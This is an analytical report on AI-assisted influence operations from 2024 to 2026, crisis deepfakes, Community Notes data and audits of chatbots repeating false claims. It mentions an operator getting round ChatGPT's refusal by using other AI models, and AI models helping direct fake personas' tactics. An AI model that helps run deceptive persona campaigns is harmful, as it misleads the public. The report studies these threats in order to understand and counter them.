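OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that hid behind people and organisations that appeared independent. OpenAI calls the Russian one "Dark Clark". Its operators ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

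Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the institute's published material was original work by these employees. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

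NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the hoax that spread furthest. The operators said they had used email to impersonate a regional education authority in Peru and trick schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

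OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, the highest rating it has given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). If the operators' account is true, the hoax also had an impact in the strict sense, because it led a school to do something it would not otherwise have done. But the evidence that the email caused the event comes mainly from the operators, who also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. AI probably gave them little help in any case, since published accounts do not establish that ChatGPT wrote the email, and a Spanish speaker could have written it in a few minutes.

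Antoniuk adds that the evidence pointed to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania. It reportedly succeeded the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency. If both are right, the successors to that agency's 2016 campaign had a chatbot but relied more on hired researchers and a forged email than on large numbers of fake accounts.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used AI more in what it published. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mainly about the US-Iran conflict, and to write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that does not show how many people read the articles.

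A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one or two fluent writers could easily produce. The benefit was therefore better English rather than more articles. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have "struggled a lot more" to write publishable articles a few years ago. That is plausible, although not every outlet checked articles before publishing them. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

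The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments, which drew few likes, views or replies, in Category 2. The operators had a capable model for both tasks, but only the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. Articles and comments differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. The difference in reach does fit OpenAI's experience of 30 covert operations, where operations that got material into real news media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

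### Operations that stayed small

Most of OpenAI's other published cases spread much less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. As with Dark Clark, the operators had what looked like a scholarly institution, but this one attracted only small audiences.

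OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Some posed as Americans to criticise data centres. They used ChatGPT to write posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they also asked it for code to automatically log in to accounts and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI rated the campaigns' impact as low (Categories 1 and 2), and CyberScoop found little evidence that they got much attention outside their own networks.

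Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much larger set of operations. OpenAI inferred from the requests that the wider effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". The operator also used more than one company's AI, so the refusal did not necessarily leave the campaign without a model.

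### The Stolen Faces network

*Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026), a study from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, identified 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts in the largest video operation among these cases. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays. Activity grew from two videos a day across three accounts to 108 a day across 157 accounts. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, and the operation was still running when the researchers published their findings.

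The operators took genuine videos of online influencers and replaced the speech. In June, for example, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. An Instagram account called Raven took the first 21 seconds, gave her an AI voice and altered her lips to match a script about Canadian job losses, American tariffs and Alberta's referendum. It then looped the footage forwards and backwards for 200 seconds.

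Steel compared the two versions frame by frame, using a correlation in which identical images score 1. Hetherington's hair scored 0.90 and her eyes 0.84, but her mouth scored only 0.61. Most of what viewers saw was therefore real footage, which lacked many of the clues that a fully generated face might give them.

The network targeted Canadians during trade talks with the United States and during several votes, including Quebec's election and the Alberta referendum. About 84% of the videos were about Canada, and those about the trade war received 71% of the plays. The most-played story, with 5.1 million views, was a false report that Trump had given Canada a 48-hour ultimatum.

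That story accounts for 23% of the network's plays, so the average of about 6,900 plays per video is a poor measure of how a typical video performed. The network also did not depend on loyal followers. Its TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States, but received about 18 million plays, or almost 600 for each of those followers. Many of those plays probably came from TikTok's recommendations.

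TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos that used real creators' footage, and the operators did not disclose their use of AI on any video. Most viewers of these videos saw no warning, and Clark and Lewandowsky found that even a clear warning does not fully remove a deepfake's influence.

AI almost certainly increased production. Without it, the operators would have needed actors or skilled editors to make more than 100 talking-head videos a day, and the influencers would have been very unlikely to take part. The effect on belief is unknown because the researchers did not survey viewers, and the 5.1 million views could include many people who scrolled past or laughed. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video is better than text at convincing people that an event happened, so video may have been a particularly good way to spread the false ultimatum.

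The purpose is also unknown. The network had no visible way to make money, unlike 340 Facebook pages that the same research centre had found earlier in the year, which profited from AI-generated fake news. The network's posting times do not fit North America, and its activity fell during the night in East and South-East Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. Steel treats these details as the only clue to the network's country of origin, and they are not enough to identify a government.

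The scripts show no consistent political aim. One account posted six videos that paired the same footage of the creator Andrei Jikh with different scripts. In one he said that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. The operators may have wanted to divide Canadians, or they may have been testing which stories attracted viewers so that they could use or sell the accounts later. If they were testing stories, the network would be more like Channel3Now than a state campaign. The network was coordinated and deceptive, but it counts as an influence operation only if its operators meant to change what people believed or did.

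### How much the AI decided

Many operations use AI for small tasks. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes fake accounts whose profile pictures came from image generators. Some promoted the president of the COP28 climate summit. Others supported a pro-Russian party in Moldova, and their pictures still had the generator's watermark in the corner. The operators could have used stolen photographs instead, but investigators can sometimes trace those to their owners.

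The table sorts the main cases by how much of the work people handed to AI.

| What AI did | Case | Decisions that AI made or informed |
|---|---|---|
| Made profile pictures | COP28 and Moldovan networks | None about the campaign |
| Wrote or polished text on request | Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines | Wording |
| Wrote posts and code to automate accounts | China-linked accounts, June 2026 | Wording; the code may simply have followed fixed rules |
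| Produced voices, lip movements and many of the scripts | Stolen Faces | Wording; it is unclear who or what chose the topics |
| Rated and rewrote articles in bulk | DCWeekly | Wording, and probably which articles to publish |
| Helped decide when fake personas should engage | A case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 | Timing and tactics |

An operation can post a lot without being very autonomous. Stolen Faces posted far more than Bogus Bylines, but a person could have chosen every topic and pressed a button for every video. An agent that ran a single account could be much more autonomous.

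None of these operations is known to meet Schroeder and colleagues' full definition of a swarm, which requires agents to adapt in real time with very little human oversight. The case from Anthropic comes closest because the model helped choose what the personas did as well as what they wrote, but it isn't known to have run the campaign with little supervision. Stolen Faces had many accounts on two platforms, but researchers found them through repeated formats, titles, captions and typing errors. A capable swarm would avoid such repetition, which also made the cruder campaigns detectable in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's tests.

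*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) describes a seven-day health campaign that AI agents ran on their own, but presents it as an illustration of what such a system can do and identifies no real operator behind it.

The disclosures show people adding AI to methods they already had. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (October 2025) reported this pattern, and a year later OpenAI still thought that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled" complex operations from before AI. Operators may see little reason to change methods that already satisfy their superiors. They may also have built more autonomous systems that nobody has caught.

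### What the caught cases leave out

Detected operations are a biased sample of all influence operations. Dark Clark's operators exposed themselves partly by asking an American company's chatbot to write their internal reports. Operators who run an open model on their own computers leave no record of their requests with an AI company.

If there were 80 careless operations and 20 careful ones, and investigators caught half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones, they would publish 42 cases, 40 of them careless. Anyone who relied on those cases would conclude that about 95% of AI operations were careless, when the true share was 80%. If the careful operations also used more autonomous AI, the published cases would understate how far it had spread.

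There is also a bias in the other direction, because journalists and researchers are more likely to notice an operation that attracts millions of views or a politician's response. Many failures may never come to light. It is therefore unclear whether the published cases make AI operations look more or less successful than they are.

Each investigator also sees only part of an operation. An AI company can read the requests its model received, but may not know what other models the operator used or what they later published. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. Steel's team could study the finished videos, but not the instructions behind them. AI companies and platforms would have to combine their records to trace a claim from the first prompt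 to the people who read it.

The companies also have their own interests. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has a stake in the debate about data centres because it wants to build them. OpenAI was also the target of one Category 1 operation it investigated, which spread false claims about ChatGPT user data. Nimmo, who invented the rating scale, now uses it to rate operations as an investigator at OpenAI. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the low ratings suggest that OpenAI does not exaggerate every threat. But outsiders cannot check its account of what users asked ChatGPT to do.

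Views are the easiest thing to count, but even genuine views can be a misleading measure of influence. OpenAI (2025) examined Stop News, an operation that published videos with an AI newsreader. Its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them. On X, the operation's main account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

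Audience figures can also be inauthentic. In another case, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name, then not again until 2024. The operators had probably taken over someone else's account, so its followers may never have chosen to follow the operation. Operators can also use automated accounts to inflate views and likes, and they have a motive to if their superiors or clients judge them by those numbers.

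A small human audience can also be misleading. Schroeder and colleagues say the pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to publish mainly for the software that collects training text for AI models, so counting its human readers would miss its intended audience.

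## Records of crises from 2024 to 2026

AI-generated fakes now appear routinely after attacks and during wars. A British review lists at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped spread false information, and many more fakes appeared during the Iran war of 2026. But in a collection of more than 150,000 fact-checking notes from X, genuine video with a false caption outnumbered AI-generated video about six to one. These records don't measure how many people the fakes convinced.

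### Fifteen crises

CETaS, the security centre that studied Channel3Now, published the review *Adding Fuel to the Fire* in February 2026. According to Think Digital Partners, the researchers read earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident to see how AI-driven falsehoods might develop. The review covers the period from the Southport attack to the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

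Accounts of the review differ on what qualified a crisis for the list. Think Digital Partners writes that AI threats "played a role" in each one, while Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* calls the role significant. Stockwell, who co-wrote the review, writes that the threats contributed to confusion, conspiracy theories and real-world harm. By any of these descriptions, a crisis could qualify even if it would have turned out the same way without AI.

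The count therefore can't show that AI makes crises worse. Showing that would require a comparison with similar crises in which AI played little part, and those are becoming hard to find. Anyone can now generate a picture in seconds, so almost any event that gets worldwide attention will attract a few fakes, and the list would keep growing even if AI never changed how a crisis ended.

It also leaves out cases where AI helped. Stockwell describes SMART, a system that uses AI to classify social media posts. After the Southport riots, it showed how quickly the false claims had spread and where in the country they were concentrated. Such information could offset some of the damage if officials had it early enough.

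### What AI did in four crises

Stockwell's submission to the Meta Oversight Board (*Meta Oversight Board*, 2025) and later *Riot Starter* describe four crises in which AI played quite different roles.

| Crisis | What AI did | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool parade, May 2025 | May have run some of the accounts that spread rumours | 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts |
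| Israel–Iran conflict, June 2025 | Made images and videos of strikes, wrecked aircraft and protests | One image had over 6 million views |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | Sharpened blurry pictures of the suspect | No figure given |
| Bondi Beach attack, December 2025 | Made a fake image of a survivor | Over 10 million views |

The Bondi image probably depended the most on AI. It appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries, which supported a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had organised the attack. The theory itself didn't need AI, just as conspiracy theorists didn't need image generators to accuse bereaved parents of being actors after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting in the United States. But no old footage existed of this man faking an injury, and AI made it easy to create apparent proof without editing a photograph by hand.

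It is less clear who was behind the image. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared it, but that does not mean the network made it.

In the Kirk case, people misled one another without necessarily meaning to. The FBI released blurry photographs of a "person of interest", and users ran them through AI upscalers, which sharpen small or blurred pictures. Upscalers cannot recover detail the camera never recorded, so they add detail that resembles the pictures they were trained on. The result can be a clear image of a face that belongs to nobody. Some of the enhanced pictures changed the shape of the suspect's face and his shirt.

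Without AI, people would have had only the blurry photographs, which also invite wrong guesses. But enhancing a photograph makes it harder for viewers to tell how little is known. Stockwell warns that such pictures could lead people to accuse the wrong man, but describes no case in which they did. Grok did, however, falsely name an uninvolved man as the killer. None of this was an influence operation, because nobody appears to have coordinated it or set out to change what people believed.

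The evidence for AI's role is weakest in the Liverpool case. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it, but a person can run one by hand. Stockwell thinks the people running these accounts wanted to earn money from engagement. They could have written the same rumour without AI, and other accounts posted 60% of the speculation.

In the Israel–Iran conflict, officials posted AI content under their own names. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, shared an AI-generated image of missile strikes with a verse from the Quran. Like the images from the Southport riots, it promoted a cause, as a poster would. Other users posted fake pictures of Israeli F-35 fighters that Iran had supposedly destroyed.

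Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video of the strike on Evin prison in Tehran. It seemed to show a precise hit on the entrance gates, but the real attack did much wider damage and killed civilians. He could have made the same claim in writing, so the uplift from AI is whatever the video added beyond a written statement. It may have added something, since Wittenberg and colleagues found that video has an advantage over text.

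Stockwell concludes that AI content helped both governments raise morale and encouraged support for retaliation. He bases this on what people posted, not on surveys of morale. Both governments could already reach large audiences, and people under missile attack have their own reasons to want retaliation.

A few fakes falsely linked other countries to the conflict. In one, Pakistan's defence minister appeared to say that his government had warned Iran of the Israeli attack. Others spread the false claim that Nigeria was sending troops to Israel. Stockwell thinks these fakes could have raised tensions if they had spread more widely. A month earlier, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a deepfake had shown Pakistan's prime minister apparently conceding defeat. Old footage can replace a fake explosion more easily than it can replace a deepfake of a leader. However, a leader can deny a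 deepfake within minutes, which is harder for anyone to do when a fake shows an unidentified street.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Brookings, an American research institute, describes false footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and of Iranian missiles hitting American warships, and satellite images that appeared to show damage to American bases in the Gulf. Some of this material was recycled from video games or from other wars, including the one in Ukraine, and AI generated some of the rest.

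Full Fact's checks include two fake AI pictures from the first weeks. One showed Iranian soldiers leading American servicemen away from a crashed stealth bomber, but one of the soldiers had three hands. The other supposedly showed a satellite that Iran had shot down. Nobody had reported such an attack, which would probably have left debris that governments and private companies could detect.

*How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that fabricated or suspect material appeared to have received hundreds of millions of views. It gives no method for that estimate, and much of the material was only suspected of being AI-generated.

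Iran's government had good reason to use AI. Broderick McDonald, who also co-wrote the CETaS review, told the magazine that the weaker side in a war often tries to undermine its opponent's morale and political resolve. Quelle and colleagues cite findings by ISD that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI images and videos exaggerating the country's military power. Brookings also cites a report that traced a coordinated deepfake campaign to the Iranian government. The campaign's accounts posted identical videos and captions at synchronised times, using the same clusters of hashtags. The videos were made with AI, but the method of spreading them was old and fairly easy to detect. A swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would have varied its captions and timing.

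Some of the AI-generated material was not meant to deceive anyone. A photograph from a pro-government rally in Tehran on 6 April shows a woman holding up an AI-generated image of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in military uniform on her phone. A count that treated every AI image from the war as disinformation would include images like the one on her phone.

Brookings argues that Iran hoped to outlast American willingness to fight by eroding public support for the war. When Brookings published its analysis, Donald Trump's base still supported the war, with signs of division. Even a sharp fall in support would not have shown that the fakes worked, because Trump had promised to end "forever wars" and his voters could object to a new one without seeing any Iranian propaganda. Testing whether they did would take a study like Eady and colleagues' study of Russian posts in 2016.

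Without AI, Iran would still have had state media, proxy accounts and plenty of old war footage. AI let it make pictures of specific events that had not happened, and make them faster and more cheaply. This is strong evidence that AI helped Iran produce false images, but it does not show whether they changed anyone's mind in the United States or Israel.

### Counting mentions of AI on X

The best figures on how common AI fakes have become come from Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, but X publishes all the notes, including those that never appear under a post.

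Brookings found words related to AI in more than 5,000 of the notes written since the start of the war. AI featured in 1.5% of notes at the time of the 2024 US election, but in 7–8% in the two months before Brookings published its analysis. The rise began before the war, with surges after the Bondi attack and violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota.

The 5,000 notes seem to cover every subject, not only fakes about the war. If they made up 7.5% of the total, volunteers wrote about 67,000 notes in the same period, and roughly 62,000 of them did not mention AI.

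A mention also does not prove that anyone used AI, as Brookings acknowledges. A volunteer may wrongly call a real video AI-generated, or use a chatbot's answer as evidence about a post that has nothing to do with AI. The search terms cause errors too. They include "bot", which people use for any account that seems automated, and "palm", which is the name of a Google model but could also match a note about Dubai's Palm Jumeirah island. They leave out Sora, Veo and Grok, and would miss many notes in Persian, Hebrew or Arabic.

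A larger study gives some idea of how far such errors matter. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 152,000 notes on misleading images and videos, written up to January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media. They also recorded how often the notes in each category mentioned AI. Their percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 notes, leaving out 14 that were too unclear to classify:

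| Type of media | Note mentions AI | Note does not mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 81 | 62 |
| Miscaptioned or edited | 22 | 821 |

More than two-fifths of the notes about AI-generated media never mentioned AI, and about a fifth of the notes that mentioned AI were about other kinds of media. These errors did not cancel out in this collection, so counting mentions would have put AI's share at about 10% instead of about 14%.

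However, Chrysidis and colleagues classified each post partly by the wording of its note, so a volunteer who wrongly described a real photograph as AI-generated might have caused the post to be misclassified. They checked 600 examples by hand and agreed with the label for 91% of the AI images and 87% of the AI videos. Brookings used different search terms and counted notes on posts without pictures, so its 7–8% does not translate directly into a share of AI content.

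The rise is still probably real, since professional fact-checkers saw a similar one over much the same period. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports that staff suspected AI in four of the checks published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. For comparison, Stockwell told a Polish news agency that AI tools had produced only 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections, according to Poland Insight. Growing suspicion may explain part of the increase in mentions on X, but probably not a fivefold rise on its own.

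### What a falling helpful rate means

As mentions of AI rose, the share of notes the community rated helpful fell. Brookings links this to the limits of a volunteer system. A company can assign its own moderators to an emergency, but it cannot control how many volunteers take part or whether they agree.

X can show more corrections even when the community rates a smaller share of notes helpful. Suppose volunteers write 10,000 notes in a quiet month and the community rates 10% of them helpful, so X shows 1,000. In a month of war they write 20,000 and the community rates 7% helpful, so X shows 1,400. But if the number of false posts has tripled, a smaller proportion of them carries a correction.

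AI content may not have caused the fall. In data collected by Chrysidis and colleagues, 36% of posts with AI-generated video had at least one note that reached a verdict, compared with 30% of posts with miscaptioned video. For images, the two rates were nearly the same. People may agree more easily about an extra hand or a visible watermark than about whether a caption is fair. However, the data end before the Iran war, and newer generators leave fewer such clues.

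Speed is a bigger problem in an emergency, because a correction that takes hours could come too late for people deciding whether to leave a building. Users typically wrote the first note on an AI-generated video 11.3 hours after the post, compared with 9.1 hours for a miscaptioned one. X shows a note later still, if at all. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research in which only about 11.5% of notes were ever published. They also cite an analysis that found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system everywhere, probably because notes appeared too late.

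### Real footage dismissed as fake

During the Iran war, some people who investigate events using public sources used AI detectors to dismiss authentic images, according to Brookings. Grok also labelled real videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about where he was. In an earlier British case, Grok falsely claimed that police footage of a protest was fake, and the claim had two million views, according to The Independent.

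Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend with politicians who denied real scandals to protect themselves. The investigators and chatbots in these cases had no such obvious interest, so their mistakes may be more convincing than a politician's denial. Brookings thinks that some people on X were also dismissing true material because it was inconvenient. This is likely, but the notes do not show anyone's motive.

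People also dismissed real footage before AI generators existed, usually by claiming that it was staged or came from another war. AI gives them an easier reason, and a detector makes that reason look as if it has been tested. To measure how much AI adds, researchers would need to compare how often people rejected genuine war footage before and after good generators became common. Müller and Choong found that this rate changed for genuine voices in a game about spotting fakes, but none of these crisis records includes a similar comparison.

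### How many fakes could do harm

Some false posts matter much less than others. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. All concerned claims that involved AI or might have done. For each claim, the researchers asked:

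- whether it would give people who believed it a substantially false understanding;
- whether enough people believed it to cause a specific consequence, such as violence or financial loss;
- whether those people had the means and motivation to act on it, immediately or after hearing similar claims repeatedly.

An item also counted as potentially harmful only if earlier research had shown that similar claims contributed to similar harm. By this test, 46 of the 112 items (41.1%) had the potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, and the other 66 (58.9%) had little or no such potential.

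| Main reason for little or no potential harm | Items |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed the claim | 24 |
| The subject was inconsequential | 19 |
| The claim was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Believers lacked the means or motivation to act | 6 |

The most common reason was that people did not believe the claims, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that supplying more falsehoods does not guarantee a larger effect. The fact-checkers judged belief from evidence about each claim's audience, which is less reliable than evidence from an experiment with a control group. Doctoral researchers who independently tested the method had warned that such judgements could be inconsistent, so the team reviewed its ratings before reporting them.

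The 41.1% figure refers to potential harm, not harm that occurred. Much of that potential lies in gradual changes to political or social attitudes, which are hard to trace to a single video. The figure also isn't specific to crises. Politics was by far the most common subject, appearing in 71 items, while only 20 concerned unrest, conflict or war, and 15 concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies.

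The figure also can't be applied to AI fakes in general, because Full Fact chooses claims partly for their potential to affect people's lives. A random sample of AI fakes would probably contain a smaller share that could do harm. But fact-checkers may miss rumours that circulate in private messages, some of which could be more dangerous than anything on a public feed.

In 33 of the 112 items, the fact-checkers were unequivocal that AI was involved. In another 13, they were "almost certain" or close to it. In the remaining 66, they called AI involvement likely or possible, or did not assess its likelihood.

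Above all, the study does not separate the harm a claim could do from the harm that AI added. In 30 items, AI-generated content announced invented government measures, either charges and fines or limits on personal freedom. One such claim was that people would have to pay £750 for using their heating after 9 p.m. It might have received the same harm rating if someone had spread it without AI, as a written post or a fake news article. A fairer test would apply the same questions to false claims made without AI in the same months and compare the results.

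The study does add to the evidence on the volume of AI claims. Confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24% of Full Fact's checks during the period, compared with 8% a year earlier. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also write that more people in the UK see AI falsehoods than ever before. That is probably true, but a sample of fact checks doesn't measure how many people saw the falsehoods.

### What might have happened without AI

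People who could not generate a misleading video with AI would often have used old footage instead. In the collection that Chrysidis and colleagues assembled, about 76% of the misleading videos were genuine footage with a false caption or context, and 13% were AI-generated. Suppose three-quarters of the people who posted AI videos would otherwise have used old footage (an invented figure). For every 1,000 misleading videos, removing AI would then have prevented only about 32, or 3%, and led people to post old clips in place of another 96.

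AI fakes attracted a disproportionate share of attention. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if it was among the top 1% that month for likes, replies and re-shares. AI videos were 25% more common among viral posts than among misleading videos overall, and AI images were 56% more common. But these figures imply that viral miscaptioned videos still outnumbered viral AI videos by more than four to one. AI fakes drew relatively more likes and fewer replies and re-shares than miscaptioned posts. People may have liked some of them as pictures, without taking them as news.

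Old footage works poorly when a deceiver needs a picture of a particular person or place. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how, in May 2023, a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon led to a small official response in the form of denials and coincided with a brief fall in share prices. In 2026, Chinese authorities detained someone who had published a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated.

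Profit could explain many fakes better than politics. McDonald describes content farms that care little about the politics of the countries they write about. In October 2026, Summers found a Facebook page that posed as an Australian news site but was run from Sri Lanka (*Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*). The page illustrated breaking stories with AI-generated images presented as photographs from the scene.

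If platforms stopped paying for views of crisis footage, they might prevent many AI fakes without having to detect any. During the Iran war, X announced a narrower measure, under which it would suspend users from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without saying so. But X relies on two things to identify such videos: file metadata, which users can remove, and Community Notes rated helpful, which are rare.

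Official silence also leaves room for rumours, whatever tools people use to spread them. After the events in both Southport and Liverpool, people claimed that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker, but riots followed only in Southport, where the police said much less about the suspect. The events differed in other important ways, most importantly that the Southport attacker had murdered children, so the comparison cannot prove that the Liverpool police prevented violence by saying more. It does suggest that a prompt, specific statement can matter more than whether AI helped to spread the rumour, as long as the police have the facts and the law allows them to speak.

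## Audits of chatbots as sources of crisis news

Some people who see a suspicious post during a crisis ask a chatbot whether it is true. Leading chatbots reject most falsehoods that have circulated for weeks, but they are less dependable in the first hours, when they may find no reliable sources. The morning after a fake video appeared in October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated an accusation from it. Nobody has measured how many people such answers mislead.

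### How a rumour becomes an answer

A chatbot's model learns from text collected months earlier, so it has no information about an attack that happened an hour ago. The chatbot has to search the web, and Stockwell warns that it may rely on poor-quality pages or viral posts.

Suppose someone had asked a current chatbot for the Southport attacker's name on the evening of the attack. The chatbot would have searched the web. Channel3Now's article would have matched the search better than the police statement, because the police had released no name and the article contained one alongside genuine police statements. The chatbot's model would then have summarised extracts from the top results. If other sites had copied the article, several extracts would have appeared to support the same name, although they all came from one post on X. The user would have received the name in a calm paragraph, without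 the small follower count or angry replies that might have cast doubt on the original post.

A better answer would have been that the police had not named anyone. But Stockwell writes that chatbots tend to answer such questions anyway, in an authoritative tone.

A model can also learn falsehoods in training. If thousands of pages repeat a claim, the model may reproduce it even without searching the web. This takes months, so it cannot supply a false name for a previously unknown attacker on the day of an attack. But it could bias models before a crisis, for instance by teaching them that a certain government stages attacks on its own people. Errors from training may also last longer. A new fact-check can change a search-based answer the same day, but a learned claim can resurface until the developer retrains the model.

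### What the audits counted

Full Fact began a trial in February 2026 that comes closest to testing chatbots on fresh rumours. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Five of the six later errors were earlier mistakes that had persisted, and some of the 39 cover several models that got the same question wrong. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

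Of the 33 early errors, 27 involved pictures or video. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok also mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched the same clip to an Israeli outlet's post from October 2024 and named a street in Tel Aviv, a false detail that could make the answer more convincing.

OpenAI criticized Full Fact for using a developer interface instead of the consumer app, and for supplying links to posts instead of the image files. The second criticism matters because most of the errors involved images. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website debunked the same claims when staff retested them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, so the retest shows little about how Gemini performs in the hours before a fact-check exists.

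NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run audits for longer, using questions built around false claims it has already catalogued. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false information in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If all the other answers were correct, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Getting more correct answers may justify the added errors when chatbots can check old claims, but declining to answer is often the best response when no facts are available.

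The average covers products with very different rates. Desmarais (2025) reports that Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of answers, while The Decoder reports a rate of 10% for Claude.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots clearly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

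The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC instead asked about news in general. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four chatbots. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 45% of answers had a significant problem. Many of these problems concerned sources, while 20% of answers contained major inaccuracies.

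| Audit | Questions | Counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten known false claims | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 falsehoods from state propaganda | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | General news questions | A major inaccuracy | 20% |

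The January figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The four rates are based on different questions, chatbots and definitions of failure, so they do not show a steady improvement. The EBU and BBC report did find progress when it compared only answers that the BBC had assessed. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

Audits built around known falsehoods overstate how often a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary use. If one news question in 100 concerns a circulating falsehood, and the chatbot repeats it 35% of the time, 0.35% of its answers contain a falsehood. But if a quarter of the questions after an attack concern a false rumour, the same failure rate would put one in almost 9% of answers. The 1% and 25% shares are invented, and the failure rate would probably rise in a crisis. The stories in NPR's test were up to seven months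 old, and NewsGuard had already researched them all.

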